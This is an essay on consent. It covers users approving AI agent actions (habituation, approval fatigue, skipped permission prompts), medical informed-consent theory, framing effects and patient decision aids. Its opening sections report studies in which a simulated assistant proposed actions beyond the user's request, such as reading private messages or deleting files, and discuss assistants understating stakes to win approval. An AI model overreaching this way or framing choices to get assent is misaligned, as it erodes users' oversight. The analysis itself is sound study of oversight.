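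People outside the software industry did better in an easier test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or sum of money involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the seven overreaching actions.

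Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Other approvals are harder to explain, such as letting it read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 allowed in each case. Another group set rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them. Before the simulation, members of this group had said an assistant should never do certain things, yet they approved 24 of the 56 requests to do them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the context, or not connected the request with their earlier answer. Participants reported feeling in control whichever design they used, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether they stopped actions they hadn't asked for.

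### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too and stops reading it. Asking more often can therefore reduce what a user understands, even if every request is clear. People also tire of making so many decisions, a related problem called approval fatigue. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People typically spent 33 seconds on the consequence summary, and at that rate a hundred requests would take 55 minutes. Few users would spend that long on approvals for an agent they use to save time.

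People were approving software requests they didn't understand before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and others, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions screen they saw when installing an app. They also cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. Jenkins and colleagues say cookie banners had much the same result, and warn that asking users to consent to every decision an agent makes would probably repeat it.

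Of the practitioners surveyed, 33.6 percent admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The commands were clearly dangerous whenever they appeared, so growing trust in the agent would not have justified the decline. Part of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests had been clicking through them quickly from the start.

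Evidence from real work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

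Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the change, because the average number of comments on the code also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they found fewer faults. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether their code improved. They acknowledge that justified trust could explain at least part of the change.

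More requests do not always lead to more careless approval. In the simulated day, people who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3 percent of the seven that went beyond the task. Others saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed the rest, and they approved 46.1 percent of the same seven. The study took about 11 minutes, though, which is probably too short for habituation to develop.

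When they get too many requests, many people turn them off. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Zhong and colleagues judged that users' review of requests had contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request had been uninformative (a few reports involved both). We can't tell from these counts how risky it is to turn requests off, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they do show how the two problems reinforce each other, since users who get hundreds of requests they can't interpret have little reason to keep reading them.

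Users who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt it more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Some of them presumably watch for trouble instead of approving each step. That may be a better use of their attention, but it means they have not approved the agent's individual actions.

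Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it is about to depart from the expected path, though they regard the right threshold as an open question. An agent could also ask users to approve whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they think harder about plans, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Users can also approve a plan without foreseeing everything it involves. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent fails to book one restaurant and moves on to another. By then it may have given the user's address to the first booking service, a possibility the user may never have considered when asking for a table.

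## How much understanding an approval needs

Many trial participants consent without knowing how the trial will assign their treatment, and many users approve commands whose effects they can't foresee. Whether these people have permitted anything depends on how much understanding valid consent requires. Philosophers call consent valid when it succeeds in permitting an act that would otherwise violate the person's rights. The findings on comprehension then seem to lead to an alarming conclusion:

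1. Consent is valid only if the person who gives it understands the information that the person asking for it has to disclose.
2. Many people who consent to research or treatment do not understand that information.
3. So much of the consent that researchers and doctors rely on is invalid.

The conclusion matters because, according to Eyal's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is impermissible without their sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even if it would help them. The exception is when other people are in grave danger.

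It is hard to deny that many people don't understand what they are consenting to. *Informed Consent* (2021), by Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, cites a survey of American cancer patients who had joined trials. Of these patients, 29 percent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure.

Even experts don't act as if they accept the conclusion. Millum and Bromwich discuss a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who had a panel of experts agree on what a person must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples for research. A third of potential participants still didn't understand all of it after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For each of several items, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who got it wrong. Either the experts had set the standard too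 high, or they were willing to enrol people without valid consent.

### Whether consent requires understanding the risks

Autonomous authorization, as Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe it, requires substantial but not complete understanding. They set out the idea in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. Their later article, *Informed Consent*, limits the risks that a patient must understand to the material ones. The person must also understand that they are authorizing something, which means taking some responsibility for the result and giving someone else the authority to go ahead. Disclosure isn't always necessary, since a doctor undergoing a familiar procedure may already know everything they need to.

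Many patients would fail even this test. That is less of a problem for Faden and Beauchamp than it might seem, because an approval that is not an autonomous authorization may still satisfy an institution's rules. They want those rules to accept few approvals that are not autonomous (false positives) and reject few that are (false negatives). But they see no rational way to decide what share of approvals, whether 60, 80 or 100 percent, must be autonomous for the rules to be morally acceptable.

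Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as communication between two people. As Dougherty presents their view in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), the doctor must convey the treatment's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient must understand them. A complete form is not enough if the patient can't follow it. Their view does not rebut the alarming argument, because it treats poor comprehension as a failure of communication and therefore of consent. Gutmann Koch (2024) would accordingly change the law to require comprehension as well as disclosure.

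Gopal Sreenivasan denies that consent requires so much. In *The Lancet* in 2003, and again in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he argued that the usual view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard. Researchers should try to make people understand, but someone who doesn't may still give valid consent. Beskow and Weinfurt suggest something similar, as quoted in a Bioethics Today essay also called *Informed Consent*.

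Sreenivasan argues that strictly requiring participants to understand a trial would stop a good deal of valuable research. The obvious justification for the requirement is that understanding lets people protect their own interests. But if independent reviewers have found that a trial's benefits to the participants alone outweigh its risks, those interests are safe whether or not the participants understand. Sreenivasan concludes that their consent can be valid as long as they know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to them, such as having injections.

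Bromwich (2014) replies in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that almost no trials meet this condition, because the researchers' extra scans and biopsies add risk without helping the participant. A few studies add nothing to ordinary care, but their patients are right to think the treatment is for their own good, so they have no misconception to excuse. Bromwich compares each trial with ordinary care. More trials would meet the condition if their benefits only had to outweigh their own risks, though a patient who would have done better outside the trial could still complain.

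Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that an ignorant decision to take part should be treated the same as an ignorant decision not to. Someone who refuses in ignorance may miss a benefit, but agreeing in ignorance lets other people do things to one's body that would otherwise violate one's rights.

Bromwich nevertheless agrees with Sreenivasan that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. Millum and Bromwich support this by comparing two researchers testing the same drug. One knows of two risks, discloses both and adds that there may be others. The other knows of a third risk but conceals it and gives the same explanation. Their participants understand the same things, but only the candid researcher seems to have valid consent. The difference must lie in the concealment, which gives the researcher illegitimate control over the decision.

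Researchers must therefore disclose the relevant facts that they know and that a participant would reasonably expect to hear. But participants need to understand only that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting.

Even this can go wrong, as in an example from Millum and Bromwich's earlier paper, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. A man called Vincent lets his doctor insert a needle into his arm. He imagines the thin kind that nurses use to draw blood, but the doctor means a much wider one for taking a muscle sample, which Vincent would have refused. If he took "needle" to cover any medical needle, he has permitted the wide one, even though he didn't expect it. If he took the doctor to mean the thin kind specifically, they have failed to communicate and he has permitted neither.

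Dougherty thinks this standard is too low and gives a good counterexample where nobody conceals anything. A refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic who doesn't share the refugee's language uses gestures to propose pulling them out, which carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers who can do it safely, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. Propping up the shelter with a beam would crush the refugee's foot. The refugee gives a thumbs-up without knowing any of this.

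The refugee understands that the medic will move them, and the medic has explained as much as anyone could. Yet Dougherty argues that the refugee's gesture isn't valid consent, and that the medic must do whatever is best for the refugee, as with someone unconscious. If that is right, valid consent requires some grasp of the major risks, the benefits and the alternatives. Dougherty's principle also allows for undiscovered risks, because it stops people from relying on a choice only when they know that the chooser was badly placed to make it. The medic knows this about the refugee, but a researcher who gave patients radium in 1900 didn't know it about the patients, because nobody yet knew radium's dangers.

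Dougherty's view seems the most plausible of these, partly because it doesn't require people to understand everything that a researcher should disclose. For example, researchers should reveal who funds a study partly so that the public can hold them to account, but a participant who misses this information may still consent validly. On this view, whether poor comprehension invalidates consent depends on which facts people have missed. The third of trial participants who did not understand the risks are a serious worry, while those who did not understand that their information was confidential are probably a smaller one.

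### Two patients

Suppose two patients need the same back operation, which carries a 1 percent risk of permanent paralysis. The surgeon explains this clearly to both. Ana barely listens and signs the form without reading it. Ben listens and reads everything, but concludes that any paralysis would wear off within a week. The verdicts below are inferences from each view, since none of these philosophers discusses Ana or Ben.

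| View | Ana, who signs unread | Ben, who misunderstands the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Has not autonomously authorized the operation | Has not done so either, if the risk matters to his choice |
| Manson and O'Neill | Invalid, because the information never reached her | Invalid, because he took in something different |
| Sreenivasan | Valid if the operation is clearly good for her | Valid if the operation is clearly good for him |
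| Millum and Bromwich | Valid if she knows she is permitting back surgery | Valid if the surgeon has no idea of his mistake |
| Dougherty | Valid if she knows roughly how likely and how bad the dangers are | Doubtful, and invalid once the surgeon knows of his mistake |

On Dougherty's view, Ana's approval can be better than Ben's, although Ben knows more. She knows that she hasn't read the form and that she is taking a risk. Ben can't have accepted a risk of permanent paralysis, because he doesn't believe there is one.

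What the surgeon knows also matters. A surgeon with no reason to suspect Ben's mistake has done nothing wrong by operating. A surgeon who hears Ben say he could put up with a week in a wheelchair and doesn't correct him is much more like the researcher who concealed a risk. The law can be more lenient than any of these views. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe, both signatures would count if a reasonable person would have understood the information.

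### Choosing not to know

Some patients say they would rather not hear the details. Testing Treatments' *Information and consent* holds that patients should have as much information as they want, when they want it. Deciding how much to hear is part of a patient's autonomy, so forcing the details on an unwilling patient would not respect it.

Dougherty explains why such a waiver can work. If the doctor has offered the information and the patient has chosen not to take it in, the patient is responsible for the gap and can't later complain about it. The same may be true of someone who tried to understand, failed, and decided to go ahead anyway. One objection is that people can't accept a risk they have never heard of. A beginner who doesn't know that pressure increases as divers descend can hardly accept its dangers. Dougherty replies that a person can know that something may go wrong, how likely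 it is and how bad it would be, without knowing what it is. A patient who asks to hear only that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous result has waived the details but still has the information they most need.

Waivers also have unstated limits. In another of Dougherty's examples, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, who agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably say they never agreed to that. Similarly, a user who tells an assistant to cut the household's costs however it likes has probably permitted it to cancel a streaming subscription, but not the family's health insurance.

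Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorize a doctor to make every treatment decision, but only if the patient understands how much they are handing over. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't infer such broad permission from a user's habit of clicking "approve" or from a setting the developer switched on.

### Standards that rise with the stakes

Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has epilepsy that drugs don't control and is considering an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation, barely skims the form and asks no questions. On their account his consent may be valid, since he probably realizes that surgeons will open his skull and put something in it. But they still think it would be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and it is more demanding when people have more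 to lose. It matters less if someone misses a detail before joining a biobank, because they are unlikely to regret it much.

Dougherty thinks the stakes affect whether consent is valid at all. The standard has to protect people without preventing worthwhile dealings between them, and the right balance varies with the choice. Consenting to a tattoo, for instance, requires a different degree of sobriety from consenting to a roller coaster ride. Dougherty, Millum and Bromwich would probably agree that the researchers shouldn't enrol Billy yet. But if the surgeons went ahead, Millum and Bromwich could accuse them only of failing in their duty of care, while Dougherty could say they had operated without valid consent, which is worse.

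If an approval requires more understanding as the stakes rise, someone has to judge the stakes, and that person is often the one who wants the approval. A surgeon can lower the standard by calling an operation routine, and an assistant can do the same by classifying a change of insurance as household administration. A doctor who dislikes a patient's refusal might also abuse the standard by raising it, demanding far more understanding from that patient than from one who agrees. Faden and Beauchamp warn that labelling a patient incompetent can set off "a train of coercive events".

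Applying the rising standard only to approvals would prevent this abuse of refusals. Dougherty and Bromwich both think that a refusal can count even when the person knows too little to consent, so a user who says no to an assistant shouldn't have to pass a test first. It is harder to stop an assistant from setting the standard for approvals too low. One option is to tie the standard to facts that are hard to misdescribe, such as the amount of money at risk and whether the user can reverse the action, and to have someone other than the assistant set the thresholds. These facts measure the stakes only crudely, because a $7,000 bill that is a nuisance to one family can be a disaster for another. Users should therefore be able to make the thresholds stricter.

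### What a user needs to understand

These philosophers wrote mainly about patients and research volunteers, so applying their views to AI agents is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Dougherty intends the central claims to hold outside medicine. Faden and Beauchamp mention that people could extend the idea of informed consent to hiring an agent, presumably a human one, although they consider themainstream meaning of the term narrower.

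Five things seem worth understanding about an agent's proposed action: its effect, the worst plausible outcome, whether the user can undo it, the alternatives, and how to stop it. Every view requires some grasp of the effect, because otherwise the user hasn't permitted this action in particular. Dougherty's view also supports including the worst plausible outcome and the alternatives, which usually include doing nothing. The worst outcome could be worse if the user can't undo the action. Knowing how to stop an agent is similar to a trial participant knowing that they may leave.

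The user doesn't need to know all five things about every action. Suppose the assistant in the insurance example proposes three actions. It could compare insurers' published prices. It could switch the family to the cheaper policy for a year, after which they could return to the old one. Or it could make the same switch by cancelling a policy that the insurer no longer sells, so the family could never buy it back.

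| What to understand | Comparing prices | Switching for a year | Cancelling for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The assistant reads published prices | The premium falls from $620 to $410 a month, and the deductible rises from $1,000 to $7,000 | The same, and the old policy ends permanently |
| Worst plausible outcome | Some wasted time | The family is $3,480 worse off after a serious illness | The family loses $3,480 in every year of a long illness |
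| Undoing it | There is nothing to undo | The family can return after a year | The family can't return |
| Alternatives | The user hardly needs to consider them | Keep the old policy or look for a lower deductible | The same, or wait until the family's needs are clearer |
| Stopping it | Tell the assistant to stop | Withdraw approval before the new policy starts | Withdraw approval before the insurer processes the cancellation |

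A general instruction to look for savings is enough permission for the assistant to compare published prices. It wouldn't be enough permission to send insurers the family's medical history for a quote, because no one could undo the disclosure.

Switching for a year requires the user to decide on that particular switch. The user should know both deductibles and understand that a serious illness could leave the family thousands of dollars worse off. They would choose better if they also knew that the switch loses money once the year's medical bills pass $3,520. But their consent doesn't seem to depend on knowing the exact figure, just as a patient can consent without knowing a risk to the nearest percent.

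Cancelling for good makes the possible loss much larger. If someone needed expensive treatment for five years and prices stayed the same, the family would lose 5 × $3,480 = $17,400. That is almost seven years of the $2,520 saving. The family might find similar cover elsewhere, but the user shouldn't count on it.

Suppose the user understands that the assistant will cancel the old policy but wrongly thinks they can buy it again next year. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the approval may be valid if the assistant has explained the situation properly and doesn't know of the mistake, since the user knows what they are permitting. On Dougherty's account, it is probably invalid because the user has badly misjudged a major risk. Either way, an assistant with evidence of the mistake should correct it before going ahead.

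The word "switch" could easily cause this mistake, as "needle" did for Vincent. The assistant could reduce the danger by asking for separate approvals to take out the new policy and to cancel the old one. The user might pay for both policies for a few days, but would consider the irreversible step on its own.

### Checking understanding and what it costs

The simplest check is to ask whether the user has understood. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* calls a person's impression that they have understood "subjective understanding", as distinct from "objective understanding", which is correct knowledge of the facts. Trial participants often overrate their knowledge, so a user's assurance is weak evidence of objective understanding. Having the user restate the plan, as in teach-back, is more informative, though it may show only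 that the user remembers the figures.

In *Grammar of ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, Bair (2026) criticizes institutions for treating understanding as a private mental state that patients acquire by receiving information. An assistant can't observe a user's mental state, but it can find out what the user can do with the information. Before cancelling the old policy, it could ask whether, if a child needed a $20,000 operation next year, the family would pay more or less than under that policy, and whether they could then go back to it. They would pay $3,480 more and could not go back. A wrong answer to either question shows the assistant what it needs to explain.

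It is worth taking a minute to check the user's understanding before cancelling a policy for good. But if the assistant asked questions before every action, approval fatigue would probably make users answer carelessly. The assistant could ask only before the few actions that the user can't undo.

A check will also produce some wrong results. Suppose 70 of 100 users understand the cancellation and 30 do not. If approval takes only a click, all 30 can approve it. If the assistant first asks a question that 63 of the 70 answer correctly and 6 of the 30 get right by luck, only those 6 can approve the cancellation without understanding it, but 7 users who do understand it are held up.

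In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the check removes 24 false positives and adds 7 false negatives. Their method clearly favors one set of rules only when it does better on both counts, so it doesn't settle whether the check is an improvement. For the cancellation it probably is, because a user who fails the check can hear another explanation and try again, whereas the family can't get the old policy back. The same check would waste time before a price comparison.

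Some users will fail more than once, and Dougherty doesn't think an asker has to keep explaining forever. If a user can't follow the arithmetic but knows that a long illness could cost the family thousands of extra dollars a year, and that they couldn't return to the old policy, they probably know enough to accept the risk. If they don't know even that, the assistant should leave the old policy in place.

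A check can also influence the decision. A user who has just imagined their child having an operation may become warier of the cheap policy than one who has just read about saving $2,520, even if both have seen the same facts.

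## How wording and selection change medical decisions

A person can understand a risk correctly and still decide differently depending on how someone describes it. Psychologists call this a framing effect when the descriptions give the same facts. The classic medical demonstration is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), in which McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

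### Surgery or radiation

Some people saw how many of every 100 patients would be alive at each stage, while others saw how many would have died. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reprint the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
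| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery carries a 10 percent risk of dying almost immediately but gives a better chance than radiation of being alive after five years. Of the 247 people who saw survival figures, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who saw deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 percent of people would have chosen differently had they seen the other version.

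Tversky and Kahneman explain the gap with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further step from that point matters less to them. Losses matter more than equal gains. Someone reading about deaths presumably starts from zero, so the difference between 0 and 10 early deaths looks large and the difference between 66 and 78 later ones looks small. Both impressions favor radiation. Someone reading about survivors also starts from zero, so the difference between 22 and 34 later survivors looks much larger than the difference between 90 and 100 early ones, which favors surgery.

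The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and business students trained in statistics as among patients. These people could surely work out that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths, but Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people don't spontaneously convert one description into the other. Someone could therefore get full marks on a comprehension test about these figures and still have chosen surgery because of the wording.

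McNeil and colleagues also found that people chose surgery more often when they knew which treatment was which, and when they saw average life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each stage. These changes affect the information people have as well as the wording. People who know that a treatment is surgery can apply what they already believe about operations, and average life expectancy doesn't show when deaths occur. A patient who mainly wants to survive the next month can't tell from life expectancy that surgery is the more dangerous choice.

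Nobody in the study was choosing a treatment for their own lung cancer, and a real patient would have more time to think and could ask questions. Most later experiments have also been hypothetical. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) gave 500 undergraduates either positive or negative versions of five kinds of medical problem, and the wording had a significant effect in all five. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a study that found the effect among people who based their choice on the figures they were given instead of on personal experience. So paying attention to an explanation may make a person more vulnerable to its wording.

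However, saying "survive" instead of "die" does not always produce a gap as large as 26 points. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* notes that some studies comparing survival and mortality wording in questionnaires found no significant difference, and others found only a small one.

### One risk described three ways

Doctors also have to choose a statistic. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of having a stroke in the next ten years from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. The doctor can truthfully say any of the following:

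- The drug halves the risk. This is the relative reduction, (2 − 1) / 2 = 50 percent.
- The drug lowers the risk by one percentage point. This is the absolute reduction, 2 percent − 1 percent.
- The doctor must treat 100 people for one to benefit. This is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, or 1 / 0.01 = 100.

Of those 100 people, 98 would have avoided a stroke anyway, one has a stroke despite the drug, and one avoids a stroke because of it. "Half the risk" probably sounds the most attractive because it doesn't show how small the risk was to begin with. The same phrase could also describe a much more useful drug or a nearly useless one.

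| Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 10 in 100 | Half | 10 percentage points | 10 |
| 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Half | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Half | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 |

The three descriptions are therefore equivalent only if the patient also knows the starting risk. A patient who hears only that the drug halves the risk lacks material information, so the problem is partly a failure of disclosure. If patients hear only that 100 people must take the drug for one to benefit, they can work out the absolute reduction, but they can't tell whether the drug removes half the risk or nearly all of it. They may also be put off by the thought of the 99 who don't benefit.

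Describing benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, or the reverse, is especially misleading. Suppose the same drug raises the risk of serious bleeding from 0.5 in 100 to 1.5 in 100. An enthusiastic doctor could say that it halves the risk of stroke and causes serious bleeding in only one extra patient in 100. A sceptical doctor could say that it triples the risk of serious bleeding and prevents a stroke in only one patient in 100. Both descriptions are accurate, and both are of a drug that prevents one stroke for every serious bleed it causes.

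Leaving out a statistic can also change choices. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes an experiment with pictographs, charts in which each small symbol stands for a patient. Some people saw only how many patients would survive, and others also saw how many would die and of what. Those who saw only the survivors were significantly less likely to want chemotherapy in addition to hormonal therapy. The assistant in the insurance example similarly has to choose what to emphasize, since it could lead with the 34 percent drop in the premium or with the deductible becoming seven times as large.

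### Decision aids

Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or web-based tools that state the decision a patient faces, describe each option's benefits and harms, and help the patient work out what matters most to them. People who use them learn more and sometimes choose differently, which makes it hard to separate informing from steering.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest systematic review of medical evidence by the organization Cochrane, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2), far more than the one to three points that simplified consent forms added under real conditions. People who used an aid were also almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and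 they regretted their decisions no more than others did.

Patients who are offered a decision aid may not read it. In *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, only 44 percent of the patients in the decision-aid group looked at the aid. The group as a whole felt better informed than patients who had usual care, but did not know measurably more.

In the previous edition of the Cochrane review, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017), people who used an aid were 14 percent less likely to choose major elective surgery, though the confidence interval only just included no effect. They were 12 percent less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer, and 65 percent more likely to start a new diabetes medication, although that last figure comes from just 447 people. Choices about other tests mostly didn't change. The aids evidently don't always lead people to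 choose less treatment.

Newer reviews cast doubt on even these shifts. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, found 42 trials that recorded treatment choices. In those trials, 46.7 percent of patients who used an aid chose the more invasive treatment, compared with 47.9 percent of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and found that the aids possibly made no difference to whether men had the screening test.

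If ten patients switch away from surgery and ten others switch to it, the average stays the same even though twenty people changed their minds. Choices may also shift in opposite directions for different operations. In Cheng and colleagues' results, patients with an aid were 30 percent less likely to choose lower-back surgery but 12 percent more likely to choose operations such as hysterectomy or the preventive removal of breasts or ovaries. However, the overall test for differences between types of surgery was not statistically significant.

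When an aid changes a decision, it may only have corrected a mistake. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* mentions a large European trial which suggested that screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer but not deaths overall. A man who had assumed that the test would lengthen his life might reasonably decline it after reading this. A pamphlet that reported only the fall in deaths from prostate cancer would also be accurate, and would probably encourage him to have the test. So teaching him something true doesn't show that an aid's writers treated him fairly.

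One test is whether people's choices match what they say matters to them. The 2024 Cochrane review found that these matches were 75 percent more common with a decision aid. This is the best evidence that the aids help people decide for themselves, but it comes from only 21 of the 209 trials. Since the aids also help people define their values, they could in principle improve the match by influencing the values people report.

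In a Chinese study, *Optimizing physician-patient communication through an integrated perspective of prospect theory*, patients facing elective surgery or other invasive procedures were much more likely to accept treatment after a structured conversation, with an odds ratio of about 3.5. If half would otherwise have accepted, that would raise the share to about 78 percent. The researchers caution against reading this as successful persuasion, because the conversation may have helped patients understand their options and reach a clear decision sooner. But their method drew on prospect theory, which explains why wording affects choices. We can't tell from the higher acceptance rate alone whether patients responded to the facts or to how the doctors phrased them.

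### Whether any presentation is neutral

These findings suggest a general argument:

1. Anyone who explains a choice has to select some facts, put them into words and present them in some order.
2. Each of these can change what the listener decides.
3. So nobody can explain a choice without steering the listener.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the lung cancer study, up to 74 of every 100 people may have preferred the same treatment whichever figures they saw, and it would be odd to say the wording steered them. The argument does show that a doctor can't escape responsibility for influencing patients by saying, "I only stated the facts."

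Even if some framing is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that every presentation is as good as any other. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which Jones is riding a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

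The simplest way to try to make an explanation fairer is to tell the patient both that 90 in 100 survive and that 10 die. Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, attributes this proposal to Faden and Beauchamp and objects that patients may cling to whichever figure comes first. There is also some evidence that people given both figures don't end up halfway between those given only one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, were more inclined towards surgery than those who saw only mortality figures. Perhaps the mortality figures alone made people too fearful, or perhaps the mention of survival made them too hopeful. We can't tell which from the experiment without some independent way to identify the right choice for each person. Giving both figures still takes little effort and spares the patient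 a calculation they might not think to do.

Absolute numbers solve the problem with "half the risk" by showing the patient how large the risk is. They don't remove framing effects, though, because the lung cancer figures were already counts out of 100 and their framing still affected decisions. Charts have a similar limitation. Chwang imagines a patient who pays more attention to red than to blue, and whose consent therefore depends on which color the pie chart uses for deaths.

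Asking about the person's aims first is more promising. A lung cancer patient whose grandchild is due in a few months has good reason to focus on the early figures, which favor radiation. One who hopes to see a young child through school may care more about the five-year figures, which favor surgery. These aims give the doctor a reason to emphasize one figure over another. Asking isn't perfectly neutral either, since a doctor can ask leading questions, and some patients won't know what they want until they have heard the options.

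### Whether framing invalidates consent

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation with a 90 percent survival rate but would have refused if the surgeon had called it a 10 percent mortality rate. Jason Hanna argues that consent like this is invalid. The patient's agreement suggests that they have waived their right not to be operated on, but the fact that they would have refused under the other description suggests that they haven't, and the two descriptions are equally informative. According to Chwang, Hanna also concludes, more tentatively, that consent never has moral force of its own.

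In *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, Gelinas (2015) replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. One reason to agree is that some patients find two treatments almost equally good. A trivial difference in wording might change which one they choose, but either choice would be consistent with what they care about. Hanna's argument seems more convincing for a patient with much stronger reasons to prefer one option.

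Chwang takes the middle position that framing effects threaten consent in the same circumstances as ignorance does. Someone can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing the risks of cycling, or after the seller says that 90 percent of riders are satisfied, even if hearing that 10 percent are dissatisfied would have put them off. Medicine has stricter rules because the stakes are usually higher and patients can't easily evaluate the information. Chwang argues that if these are good reasons to remove a patient's ignorance, they are also good reasons to remove framing effects. Chwang also argues that it would be irrational to change one's values merely because of the words one has just read, in response to the objection that a new description could change what a patient values without making them any less rational.

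On this view, the doctor should try to help the patient reach a decision that would stay the same however the options were described. Chwang suggests explaining framing effects to patients, and cites a study in which the effects disappeared after people listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information most relevant to their choice. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is much more doubtful, and quotes the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's view that there is little evidence for removing people's biases by teaching them about those biases. Both could be right, because listing reasons makes patients do some of the thinking, while a warning only tells them they might be making a mistake.

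*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* also argues that patients don't need this protection for their consent to be valid. Two equivalent descriptions contain the same information, so choosing one deceives nobody. A customer who buys a couch because "90 percent last over five years" has consented to the purchase, even if the salesperson chose those words to get a sale. Doctors also have a duty, separate from consent, to benefit their patients, so if some framing is unavoidable, they should use it to guide the patient towards the treatment that best achieves what the patient wants. Shlomo Cohen similarly holds that doctors may sometimes use framing for a patient's benefit.

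This puts a lot of trust in the doctor's judgment. The physicians in the lung cancer study were as susceptible to the wording as the patients, so a doctor who steers a patient towards surgery may favor it only because of how a textbook presented the figures. The doctor also has to know what the patient wants, which requires asking. Once the patient has answered, the doctor can usually recommend a treatment openly and give reasons, without relying on an influence the patient doesn't notice.

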